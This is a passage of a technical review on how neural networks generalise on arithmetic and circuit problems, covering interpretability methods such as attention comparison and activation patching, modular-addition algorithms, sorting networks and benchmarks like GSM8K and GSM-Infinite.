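The small transformer avoids such a build-up by rounding after every pass, but this can't fully explain its advantage. The ordinary looped transformers were already close to chance on arithmetic when run for one more pass than in training, which suggests that they never learned a reusable step.

### How much the design contributes

The strategy of starting with the deepest brackets is built into the small transformer. Its design fixes the running totals, the search for the highest total and the separation into groups. It also confines attention to a single subexpression, copies everything outside it unchanged and stops when there are no brackets left. The model had to learn which tokens count as 1, −1 or 0 (and so which are brackets), which tokens go to the operator, and the table of one-step results. For Boolean expressions, there are only $3^7 = 2{,}187$ ways to assign the values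 1, −1 and 0.

The training targets also give the network information about which operation comes last, because they put the answer at the position of the outermost operator. An ordinary label would contain only the answer. This position no longer matters in the test, because the program reads whatever value is left in the sequence.

The training set also contains every possible one-step result, so the experiment tests only productive generalisation. If 7×8 were removed from all the training problems, the network would probably get it wrong, because nothing in its design relates one entry of the multiplication table to another.

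The ordinary looped transformers lack all of these features, so the comparison doesn't show which ones are essential. One useful test would be to give a looped transformer the bracket depth of each token as an extra input. If that succeeded, the main obstacle would be finding the structure. Another would be to add rounding without the bracket rule. If only that version succeeded, the main obstacle would be keeping the intermediate results exact.

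Ito and colleagues describe their network as the most constrained in a range of designs that also includes CRvNN and the Neural Data Router of Csordás and colleagues, and say that it trades flexibility for exactness. Results from the more flexible designs support this description. The Neural Data Router has a copy gate that learns when to leave a value unchanged, whereas the small transformer uses a mask set by rule. When Ray Chowdhury and Caragea trained the Neural Data Router on a million ListOps problems of up to depth 6, it scored 95% on depths 8 to 10, but only 18% on problems of 900 to 1,000 tokens, and running it with more layers did not help.

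Exactness limits the network to a narrow range of problems. The theorems apply only to fully bracketed expressions. In its current form, the network cannot handle subtraction, because 7−4 and 4−7 produce the same token counts. It cannot do long addition either, because it combines tokens only within one small group at a time and cannot pass on a carry.

Operators with many inputs are a problem for the lookup, because three digits can form 220 different counts but ten can form 92,378. One can split a maximum of ten digits into a series of two-input maxima, which makes the circuit deeper, but one can't split a median into smaller medians. More inputs are also difficult for other networks. In *Beam Tree Recursive Cells*, even a network that received the correct tree scored only 77% on operators with ten inputs after training on at most five.

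The most useful result for the benchmark is that the split is solvable. Problems of depths 1 and 2 contain enough information for a network with the right built-in assumptions to solve problems of depth 30, so a failure at depth 3 cannot be explained simply by the test being impossible. The ordinary looped transformers and CRvNN failed the test under this training budget, but CRvNN succeeded after training on six depths, which shows how much a score depends on the range of training depths. Running the same test with training depths up to 2, 4 and 6 would measure how many levels each design needs before it generalises.

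## What a correct answer reveals about the learned algorithm

A high score on problems much larger than those a network trained on suggests that the network has learned to evaluate circuits gate by gate, but doesn't prove it, because a different calculation can produce the same answers.

A correct answer may not reveal how a network computed it, partly because many circuits can compute the same polynomial. A network might factorise an expression before evaluating it, as Ito and colleagues point out. Expressions made of digits offer similar choices. A network can evaluate (2+3)×4 as 5×4 or as 8+12, and both give 20.

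Two rules can agree on every problem in a test and disagree on problems outside it. Suppose two networks add digits modulo 10. One drops the tens after every addition. The other keeps the full total, which it can represent only up to 99, and gives the last digit at the end. Both are always right when adding up to 11 digits, because eleven 9s make 99. With 12 digits, the total exceeds 99 in about one in 8 million random problems, so a test would almost certainly miss the difference. The total exceeds 99 in 0.8% of problems with 16 digits and in almost half of those with 22.

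### Comparing attention with the circuit

Ito and colleagues propose comparing a network's attention weights with the circuit's adjacency matrix, a table of its edges, to find out which calculation the network carries out. The circuit for (2+3)×4 has five gates and four edges. In its matrix, a 1 means that the gate in that row receives the value of the gate in that column.

| Receiving gate | 2 | + | 3 | × | 4 |
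|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| + | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| × | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attention weights form a similar table, in which each row shows how much one position gathers from each of the others. If the network follows the circuit, the position of + should attend to 2 and 3, and the position of × to + and 4. Ito and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between the two tables but don't give a formula. One option is

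$$D = \sum_{i \in \{+, \times\}} \sum_j \left(A_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{2} M_{ij}\right)^2,$$

where $A$ contains the attention weights and $M$ is the adjacency matrix. The factor ½ is necessary because the attention weights in a row add up to 1, while each operator's row in $M$ contains two 1s. The formula skips the rows for the digits, which contain only zeros and which attention therefore cannot match. A perfect match gives $D = 0$, and attention spread evenly over all five positions gives $D = 0.6$.

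Ito and colleagues also propose using the distance as a penalty in training. Training would then minimise the error in the answer plus $\lambda D$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Like step supervision, this gives the network part of the algorithm, in this case which values belong together. If attention matches the circuit after such training, the match is little evidence of what the network would have learned on its own.

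The comparison also depends on the notation. Ito and colleagues say that limiting operators to two inputs gives a circuit as many gates as its written form has tokens, but this is true only without brackets, since ((2+3)×4) has nine tokens and five gates. Prefix and postfix notation need no brackets, so their counts match. In a decoder, where a position can't use information from later ones, only postfix notation allows each gate to be computed at its own token, because every operator comes after its inputs, as in 2 3 + 4 ×.

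Attention weights can match a circuit perfectly without showing what the network learned. They show where a position gathers information from, but not what it gathers or whether later layers use it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained some transformers with constant attention to add two numbers. Every position gathered equally from both numbers, as the circuit for $a + b$ prescribes, but this pattern was fixed before training began, so what the networks learned about addition was in their other parts.

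A poor match doesn't rule out a correct algorithm either. A network that evaluates (2+3)×4 as 8+12 is correct but needs different edges. Information can also move to an intermediate position in one layer and on to the operator in the next, so neither layer's attention table contains the direct edge.

### Changing values inside the network

Stronger evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change something inside the network and observe how this affects the answer. The simplest kind is ablation, which removes a component or sets its values to zero. A more informative kind copies internal values from the network's run on one problem into its run on another.

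Suppose a network correctly answers 0 to (2+3)×4 modulo 10. The researchers then run it on (6+1)×9, record the values at the position of + after some layer, and copy them into the first run. If these values represent the sum in the brackets, the network should now compute 7×4 and answer 8. If it answers 3, the answer to the second problem, the copied values already contained that answer. If it still answers 0, it probably doesn't use the sum at that position after that layer. Because 2×4 also ends in 8, an answer of 8 can't distinguish a stored 7 from a stored 2, so the researchers should also try an odd number in place of the 4.

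Ablating part of a network (setting its values to zero) and copying in its values from another input can lead to opposite conclusions about that part. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Ablating 12 selected neurons (individual values in the feed-forward networks) reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while ablating 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. These values hardly varied between questions, so the model relied on their presence, but nothing suggested that they carried information about a particular city.

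### One network that combines two mechanisms

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, used several of these methods to work out how a transformer solves problems such as c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=?. The problems use 12 variables and addition modulo 59. The transformer has two layers, each with one attention head, and only the second layer has a feed-forward network.

The training set left out about 30% of the $59^2 = 3{,}481$ pairs of numbers, including when one or both numbers came from variables. Certain variables also never appeared in one of the two positions in the sum during training. The network correctly answered 99.4% of problems with new pairs and 99.6% of problems with variables in new positions. The second result is an example of strong systematicity.

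Reversed pairs alone may not explain the first result. The training set could apparently still contain 3+1 when 1+3 was missing, but if the researchers removed pairs at random, the reversed pair was also missing for about 30% of the withheld pairs. A network that relied only on reversed pairs would therefore have scored about 70%.

The first layer copies the name of each assigned variable to the position of the number after it, so the position of 17 also stores the name b. It also copies the two terms of the sum, b and 19, to the position of the equals sign at the end. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to 17, which is stored with the name b, and to 19. The feed-forward network then adds the two numbers.

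Exoo and colleagues tested whether addition is a separate mechanism by bypassing the lookup and giving the feed-forward network the internal representations of two numbers. It correctly added all but 2 of the 3,481 possible pairs (99.94%). In the full network, the input to the feed-forward network was almost the same whether a problem stated a number directly or through a variable, so the network uses one addition mechanism for both kinds of problem.

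This example also shows the limits of comparing attention with a circuit. The second layer's attention matches the edges from 17 and 19 to the addition gate, except that the equals sign replaces the plus sign. The first layer's attention to variable names doesn't correspond to any of these edges, but without it the second layer could not find the 17.

The network learned to add before it learned to look up variables. It could add plain numbers after about 5,000 training steps, and its accuracy on problems with variables rose sharply between steps 5,300 and 5,400. At step 14,500, it still failed completely when the variable b came second in the sum, a position withheld from training, but it had largely overcome this by step 16,000. Since the network could already add, these errors came from lookup, but a total score would not have distinguished them from errors in addition.

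Exoo and colleagues analysed only one run in detail. A second run went through similar stages at different times and had trouble with a different variable. The task also needs only one round of lookup and one addition, so it doesn't show how a network would handle a variable defined through other variables.

### Two ways to sort a list

An analysis of one successful network may not apply to others, even those with the same design and training data. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of distinct whole numbers, usually 16 per list. The networks had one attention head per layer and no position encoding. The networks output the sorted list one number at a time, so at each step they had to find the next larger number.

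All the networks learned to sort lists of the training length perfectly. Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer from each network. Some, which they call single-stage, still sorted every list correctly, while the others, which they call two-stage, sorted almost none. The two groups differed only in their random starting weights. With both layers intact, the two-stage networks remained almost perfect on longer lists, while the single-stage networks failed.

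The main reason seems to be that numbers in longer lists are closer together. If 16 numbers come from the range 1 to 128, neighbours in the sorted list are 7.6 apart on average. If the list contains all 128 numbers, every gap is 1. Single-stage networks have trouble with small gaps and fail on lists of consecutive numbers even at the training length. With 16 numbers from 1 to 128, a random list is made up of consecutive numbers about once in $10^{18}$ tries, so random testing would almost certainly miss this weakness. As with the totals above 99, the two rules agree on nearly all short problems.

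Interventions on the two-stage networks suggest that each layer's contribution depends on the size of the gap to the next number. Gatmiry and colleagues forced the attention in one layer onto a chosen number and checked whether the network then wrote that number. When they redirected the second layer, it nearly always did. When they redirected the first layer without changing what it passed to the second, it sometimes did when the next number was close, but less and less often as the gap grew. There is also evidence that the first layer gives the second an upper limit for its search, leaving fewer numbers to choose from.

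Small changes in the scale of the starting weights changed how many networks learned the two-stage method. When both layers started at a scale of 0.010, 26% of the networks were two-stage. When the second layer's scale was raised to 0.013, all of them were, and when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead, none were. Scores on lists of the training length would not have distinguished the two-stage networks from the others.

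Networks with more layers do not always generalise better. At finding the smallest number in a list, single-stage networks did better on longer lists. For sorting, two attention heads per layer were enough for both kinds of network to handle longer lists.

### Clock, pizza and a common description

The two kinds of sorting network give different answers on long lists, but networks can also reach the same answers in different ways. Zhong and colleagues studied this in addition modulo 59, which has so few problems that one can test a network on all of them.

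Many of their networks placed the 59 numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles of two numbers, as the network of Altabaa and colleagues does with three numbers. The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and 2 and 8 are on the same line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so a network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

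For inputs $a$ and $b$, the two algorithms give a possible answer $c$ the following scores, and the network chooses the answer with the highest score:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

Here $w = 2\pi k/59$, where the whole number $k$ determines the order of the numbers around the circle. Both scores are highest when $c$ is the correct sum. The extra factor in the pizza score becomes small when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On the clock face, the centre is the midpoint of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. Networks compensate by using several circles with different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer on another. In one pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer in 32.8% of cases and three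 circles in 91.4%.

The extra factor makes it possible to tell from the output scores which algorithm a network uses. In a network with constant attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula for about 75%. A network with ordinary attention behaved as if it used the clock algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues gradually replaced constant attention with learned attention, the networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm at a point that depended on their width.

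Many networks fitted neither description. Among the transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% of those with four layers met the strict criterion for arranging the numbers in circles.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clock and pizza are two versions of one algorithm. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The theorem doesn't apply directly to 59, which is prime. But each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and combining neurons from several circles singles out the answer. In its mathematical model, the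 number of circles required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the paper's experiments with different designs and moduli agree with this.

They compare clock and pizza to two programs that use the same search procedure but store their data differently. The description that covers both algorithms explains why networks with different designs end up with similar representations. A more detailed description that separates them is better at predicting errors, because only the pizza algorithm has a systematic weakness for numbers on opposite sides of a circle. Whether the two networks have learned the same algorithm therefore depends on how much detail one cares about.

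### More than one explanation for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests lead to a single explanation of a given network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could list all its possible subnetworks.

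They found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each subnetwork had an average of 536 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' values. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for neurons whose values they could exchange between inputs with exactly the effects the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test, with a total of 159 different assignments of neurons. Even an intervention like the one with 7×4 can therefore support several incompatible explanations.

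XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation can easily match a network by coincidence. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Arithmetic expressions should reduce the number further because there are so many of them, but they also need larger networks, which leave more places for an explanation to fit. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

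Yavuz found a similar ambiguity in pretrained language models with questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a question about the first step could change the model's preference from Paris to France. This kind of switch occurred in 28 cases across three models, and in 17 of them, two separate subsets of the 12 neurons were each enough to cause it. Finding a group of neurons that changes the answer therefore doesn't show that no other group can.

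### Partial rules in language models

Large language models can also get arithmetic right without one general procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) calls what they use a "bag of heuristics" and classifies individual neurons by the simple rules they follow. One neuron, for example, favours results from 4 to 6 and results with the digit pattern 005. Together, many such rules can determine an answer. If one favours results between 150 and 160 and another those ending in 8, only 158 satisfies both. A model with enough of these rules can be right most of the time, but there is no reason to expect them to cover much larger numbers.

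*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) also suggests that gemma-2-2b, a language model with 2 billion parameters, doesn't use one method for all additions. Sun divided additions into 64 kinds by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from 1 to 8. For each kind, Sun estimated how important each of the model's roughly 79,000 internal connections was, and then compared the rankings.

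The 64 kinds formed about five groups, including one in which the first number was longer and one in which the second was. The order of the numbers makes no difference to a sum, but in some cases swapping their lengths changed the model's accuracy by more than 20%. In a similar experiment, another model, phi-1.5, evaluated Boolean expressions containing only "not" and a truth value. Adding brackets never changes the value of such an expression, but it reduced the model's accuracy by 40% and changed the pattern of important connections.

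The number of groups depends on how similar two rankings have to be to be grouped together. With a looser criterion, all 64 kinds of addition fell into one group, so they share some components. Sun acknowledges that the method can't recognise when different connections carry out the same algorithm.

### Can internal measurements predict generalisation?

Sun's results link internal differences to weaknesses within one model. A harder test is to predict which of several networks will do best on a new kind of data. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) made such predictions for 48 image classifiers with four designs, four training objectives and three methods of preventing overfitting. The main data set contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. The networks were trained on three of these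 styles and tested on the fourth.

For each kind of object, Banerjee and colleagues identified the network mechanism involved (which they call a circuit) and compared it between the training styles. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the mechanism for object $i$ in one style and the mechanism for object $j$ in another, and there are $c$ kinds of object, the score is

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii} - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} S_{ij}.$$

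A network scores highly if it uses the same mechanism to recognise dogs in photographs and paintings, but a different one for horses. Across the 48 networks, ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with ranking by accuracy on the new style. Three measures that compare the networks' internal values, without looking at how the parts connect, reached 0.58, 0.23 and 0.14. A better comparison is accuracy on new images in the training styles, which is much simpler to measure and reached 0.73, so the internal score adds information, though less than the other three measures suggest. On two larger image collections, the internal score reached 0.82 and 0.79, against 0.68 and 0.62 for accuracy on new images in the training styles.

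Banerjee and colleagues assume that a better score goes with better accuracy on new data. Their experiments support this, but they have no general proof and tested the method only on images. For arithmetic, one could compare the mechanism a network uses for multiplication at depths 2 and 4, and use the similarity to predict its accuracy at depth 10. Such a measure could be especially useful for arithmetic because accuracy on familiar problems can't rank networks that all reach 100%.

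In the sorting study, however, reliance on the second attention layer was associated with success on longer lists in sorting but with failure in finding the minimum. An internal measure that works for one task may give the wrong ranking for another, so it needs testing on each new task.

### What a known circuit makes possible

These methods are easier to apply to algebraic circuits because the correct value at every gate is known. Before copying the value of 6+1 into (2+3)×4 in place of 2+3, an experimenter can calculate that the answer should change to 8. The generator can supply thousands of such pairs, including pairs chosen so that competing explanations predict different answers.

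The same approach helps to find rare failures. If an experimenter can write two possible rules as programs, another program can search for problems on which the rules give different answers. These might be sums above 99 or, in the sorting task, lists of consecutive numbers. The experimenter can then test the network on those problems without waiting for them to turn up in a random sample.

But the known circuit describes only one way to calculate the answer. For (2+3)×4, a network that follows the written expression first computes 5, while one that multiplies out the brackets first computes 8 and 12. Finding a 5 inside the network would therefore be evidence that it follows the written circuit, though it would not rule out every other explanation, and the network could still have a general method if no 5 were found.

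Tests of any kind also cover only finitely many problems, so showing that a network is correct at every depth requires a proof about its weights. Such a proof is feasible for the small transformer that removes one level of brackets per pass, even though its learned attention weights often differ from the hand-set ones. Its design fixes the order of evaluation, so for arithmetic modulo 10 it would be enough to confirm that it identifies brackets correctly, ignores blanks and solves all 200 one-step problems. An ordinary transformer has no built-in division into steps, so one would first have to prove that it works in steps.

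## Circuit problems, natural data and pretrained language models

Most of the networks described so far learned only from generated problems. The language models that people use learn mainly during pretraining, from large collections of text, and researchers often test them on questions written by people. GSM8K, for example, has about 8,500 school mathematics problems in English. Circuit problems are less realistic than these, but they give the experimenter much more control over what a network has seen and what a test requires.

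### What control makes possible

When a pretrained model solves a GSM8K problem, its training text may have contained the same problem, perhaps with different numbers, and this is hard to rule out. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by training networks from scratch on word problems from their own generator. They reduced each solution to a template by removing its numbers and names, then used a fixed formula to assign each template a number from 0 to 22. They trained on problems whose templates were assigned 0 to 16 and tested on the rest, so no test problem was a training problem with new numbers.

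Pretraining can also undermine a split that withholds words from certain contexts. COGS is a set of generated English sentences that a network must translate into logical formulas. In its training set, "hedgehog" appears only in the subject of a sentence, and one of the tests uses it as an object. The trillion tokens of web text used to pretrain the language model T5 almost certainly include "hedgehog" as an object. Replacing the withheld words with made-up ones such as "bahufowu", or with new tokens whose internal representations start out random, tests whether this prior exposure matters. The table gives T5's accuracy after training on each version.

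| Withheld words | Familiar contexts | New contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English words | 97% | 96% |
| Made-up words | 70–78% | 74–80% |
| New tokens | 79% | 37% |

The made-up words lowered accuracy by about 20 points in both new and familiar contexts, so the drop is a sign of trouble with unfamiliar words rather than with new combinations. With the new tokens, accuracy differed greatly between the two kinds of context, a gap that the ordinary words had hidden. Pretraining may even have hurt performance here. On the full generalisation test with new tokens, a smaller T5 scored 75% without pretraining and 28% after full pretraining.

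A generator can also produce as many problems as an experiment needs. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-Infinite*, sorted the roughly 1,300 test problems of GSM8K by the number of operations they need. Most need three or four, and only 26 need exactly eight. With so few problems, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so it is hard to compare two models at that difficulty. By contrast, there are about $1.7 \cdot 10^{18}$ expressions with ten operators and single digits, so a randomly chosen one is very unlikely to be in any model's training text.

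The experimenter can also change one feature of a task and leave the rest alone. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) does this with familiar tasks, such as addition, by using a base other than 10. In base 8, $7 + 5$ is written 14, meaning one eight and four ones. Column addition works the same way, except that one carries at 8 instead of 10. The paper reports that as the numbers got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases, so practice with ordinary numbers probably explains part of its skill. But models that did well on the ordinary tasks mostly did well on the altered ones too, so some of what they had learned carried over. A similar test with circuits could keep the expressions and change the modulus.

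### What generated problems leave out

In one GSM8K problem, Betty wants a wallet that costs \$100 and has half the money. Her parents give her \$15 and her grandparents give twice as much as her parents. The amount she still needs, $100 - (50 + 15 + 30) = 5$, takes little arithmetic to compute. The main difficulty is working out which calculation to do, because the reader has to infer that the gifts add to Betty's savings and that the question asks for a difference. A bracketed expression already gives the calculation.

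Natural problems also require knowledge of the world. Ye and colleagues deliberately left out sentences such as one about a candle that burns for 12 hours at an inch per hour, which makes sense only to someone who knows that candles get shorter. Problem generators also have to fill gaps that people tolerate. For example, Ye and colleagues assume that all dance studios of the same kind contain the same number of backpacks, and Zhou and colleagues tell the model that any animal the problem doesn't mention doesn't exist. A model could evaluate circuits perfectly and still fill such gaps poorly on its own.

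### Whether benchmarks agree

If several benchmarks measure the same ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, tested this for compositional generalisation with six kinds of model and 18 splits of four data sets. Programs generated two of the data sets, SCAN and COGS. In the other two, GeoQuery and Spider, models translate questions written by people into database queries.

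The rankings were compared using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Six models form 15 pairs. If there are no ties, a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of these pairs have the same order on both splits. The last column of the table applies this formula to the averages.

| Rankings compared | Average $\tau$ | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|
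| Same split, different training runs | 0.76 | 88% |
| Two natural splits | 0.54 | 77% |
| Two synthetic splits | 0.22 | 61% |
| One synthetic and one natural split | 0.19 | 60% |

Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits had a $\tau$ above 0.7. Two splits were more likely to agree if they came from the same data set than if they tested the same idea of compositionality, such as generalising to longer sequences, so a split's name doesn't reliably indicate what it measures.

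Some of the disagreement is probably noise. On the SCAN split that withholds combinations with the word "jump", T5 scored 95% and the other five models scored below 1%. Ten of the 15 model pairs therefore compare two models that both failed, so their order means almost nothing. The two natural data sets were also more likely to agree with each other, because both involve database queries and use the same four types of split. Even so, synthetic scores predicted the ranking on natural questions poorly, and nothing suggests that circuit benchmarks would be an exception.

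Defenders of controlled tests can reply that an experiment on a mechanism doesn't need to predict overall performance. For example, Ye and colleagues found that a network with 16 narrow layers solved longer problems than a network twice its size with 4 wide layers. Because they controlled the training data, they could attribute the difference to the networks' shape. Comparisons based on loss over internet text had suggested that only total size matters. Ye and colleagues say their findings may not apply directly to models like GPT-4.

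The reply supports claims about what a given design learns from given data, but not the claim that a model with a higher circuit score is better at reasoning in general. That broader claim is a prediction, and it needs the kind of evidence that Sun and colleagues looked for and mostly failed to find.

### Multiplication as a graph

*Faith and Fate* by Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) is one of the best-known attempts to test language models in this way. It describes long multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list as computation graphs, in which every intermediate value is a node. To multiply 49 by 7, one computes $7 \cdot 9 = 63$, writes 3 and carries 6, then computes $7 \cdot 4 + 6 = 34$ and writes 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. Like the column-by-column circuit for long addition, the graph becomes wider and deeper as the numbers get longer.

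In the first half of 2023, ChatGPT solved 55% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers and GPT-4 solved 59%. Dziri and colleagues then trained an older model, GPT-3, on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect at the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on every written step did not help with problems that had wider or deeper computation graphs. Continuing one training run far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off cost \$50,000 and did not improve results on larger problems.

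They concluded that the models match fragments of a calculation to fragments seen in training. The fragments needed for problems the models solved correctly had occurred more often in the training data than those needed for problems they got wrong. This is a correlation, but the models' written steps also support the conclusion. When the models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size left out of training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one faulty step. Some digits don't require the whole calculation. The last digit of a product, for instance, depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. This fits with the partial arithmetic rules that researchers later found inside other language models.

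Dziri and colleagues also argued that independent, uncorrected errors must accumulate. A calculation of 100 steps is then entirely right 37% of the time if the error rate per step is 1%, but 99% of the time if it is 0.01%. The argument also applies to people who calculate with a fixed error rate. It implies that accuracy eventually falls, but not after how many steps. It also assumes that mistakes stay uncorrected, which isn't true of models that check their work.

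### Arithmetic graphs as word problems

Ye and colleagues' generator, iGSM, turns arithmetic graphs into English. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about animals and their organs. Each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in the marsh. The task is to find how many organs the marsh contains, with all arithmetic modulo 23. The problem also includes an irrelevant sentence about walruses.

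The marsh has $18 + 3 = 21$ manatees. Each has $21 + 18 = 39$ organs, which is 16 modulo 23, and the total is $21 \cdot 16 = 336$, or 14. With $w = 18$, the calculation is

$$(w + 3) \cdot \big((w + 3) + w\big).$$

The circuit computes $w+3$ once and uses it twice, which the formulas of Ito and colleagues do not allow. The text also omits the fact that a manatee's organs are its ilea plus its salivary glands, so solving the problem requires knowing which things count as organs. The circuit has three operators, but iGSM counts five operations because it includes setting $w$ to 18 and copying the number of manatees to the number of glands. Operation counts from different generators are therefore not directly comparable.

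GSM-Infinite builds on the same idea but serves a different purpose.

| | iGSM | GSM-Infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Training small networks from scratch and testing them | Testing existing language models |
| Overlap between training and test problems | None, even between templates | Unknown for the models tested |
| Operations that a problem can leave unstated | Addition and multiplication | All four |
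| Irrelevant sentences | A few | As many as the tester wants |
| Largest problems | 32 operations | More than 100 operations |

Zhou and colleagues create problems with unstated subtraction and division by building a graph in the usual direction and then hiding one of the early values. For example, if a problem gives the total number of animals and the number of lions, the model has to subtract to find the number of monkeys. On problems of medium difficulty, 17 of the 18 models they tested did worse in this reverse direction.

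In tests in early 2025, GPT-4o's accuracy on the hardest type of problem, without irrelevant sentences, fell below 50% at 18 operations. Models trained to reason at length before answering could handle much longer problems. o3-mini fell below 50% at 70 operations and DeepSeek-R1 at 100. Most of the accuracy curves were S-shaped, staying high at first and then dropping quickly. With a constant error rate per operation, accuracy would fall most steeply at the start. Either each operation becomes less reliable in longer problems, or something else fails, such as keeping track of which quantity is which.

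The irrelevant sentences form extra branches of the graph. All the connecting arrows lead away from the quantities needed for the answer, so the branches cannot affect it, but their wording resembles the rest of the problem. When such sentences brought the text to 8,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3's overall score fell by about three quarters, and at 32,000 tokens it was down by more than 90%. The necessary calculation was no longer than before, so one could not have predicted this drop from depth and size alone.

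A model's score on such a benchmark can drop for reasons other than its ability to calculate. On the simplest type of problem, some models wrote such long solutions that they hit the limit on output length. Zhou and colleagues had to change the question to avoid this.

### Examples from one class, a question from another

In their 2025 Perspective, Ito and colleagues suggest two ways of using circuits with pretrained models. The first is to put a few solved problems from one class of circuits into the prompt, followed by a question from another class. For example, the prompt might contain five solved expressions of depth 2, followed by one of depth 6 for the model to evaluate. Varying the classes shows how accuracy changes with the circuit divergence between the examples and the question.

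An expression of depth 6 is new to a network trained from scratch on expressions of depth 2. A pretrained model, however, has learned from far more than the five examples. Its training text may include nested arithmetic of every depth, along with program code that evaluates such expressions. The model has almost certainly not seen the particular expression before, but it may have seen others like it. A correct answer could therefore come from the examples or from pretraining, and "out-of-distribution" has no clear meaning because nobody outside the company that trained the model knows the training distribution.

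*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) shows how much a model's score can depend on its training. It tested six large models on generated logic problems of depths 4 to 32. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained specifically on such problems, solved 40% at depth 28. Among the six large models, only Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, matched it. Someone who didn't know how the small model was trained might take its score as a sign of general reasoning ability.

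The prompt test can still measure what the examples contribute. The experimenter could ask the same depth-6 questions with depth-2 examples, with depth-6 examples and with no examples. If the first two scores are equal and the third is lower, the examples probably did little more than explain the notation. If the deeper examples help more, the model is learning something about depth from the prompt.

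### Checking every written step

The second suggestion is to have the model write out its steps so that each one can be checked against the circuit. Puduppully and colleagues did this with iGSM, using 124-million-parameter networks that they trained from scratch on correct solutions with up to 15 operations. Their program checks that each step uses only quantities defined earlier, that these are the ones the problem prescribes, that the arithmetic is right and that the last step answers the question.

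| Operations | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with invalid steps |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, only about 40% of all problems had both a correct answer and valid steps. The answer score therefore overstates how often the network followed the graph, most of all on the problems furthest from training.

Some invalid steps are more serious than others. In the manatee problem, the network should add the salivary glands to the ilea. If it adds the number of manatees instead, it still computes $21 + 18$, because the two quantities happen to be equal, but the program marks the step as wrong. Almost half of the invalid solutions at 23 operations were in a format the program couldn't read. The program also misses some errors because it doesn't check whether a step adds or multiplies. The figures come from a single training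 run.

A further experiment weakens the case that the written steps record how the network computes. Puduppully and colleagues trained networks on solutions in which they scrambled the words of roughly the first tenth of the sentences. These networks learned to write scrambled openings, so none of their solutions passed the check, yet they got 60.1% of the answers right at 23 operations, slightly more than the network trained on clean solutions. Networks trained to answer without any steps scored 17.7%, hardly better than the 15% for always answering 0. The written text clearly helped, even when it was not a valid derivation. A failed check shows that the written solution is wrong, but researchers have to intervene inside the network to find out what it computed.

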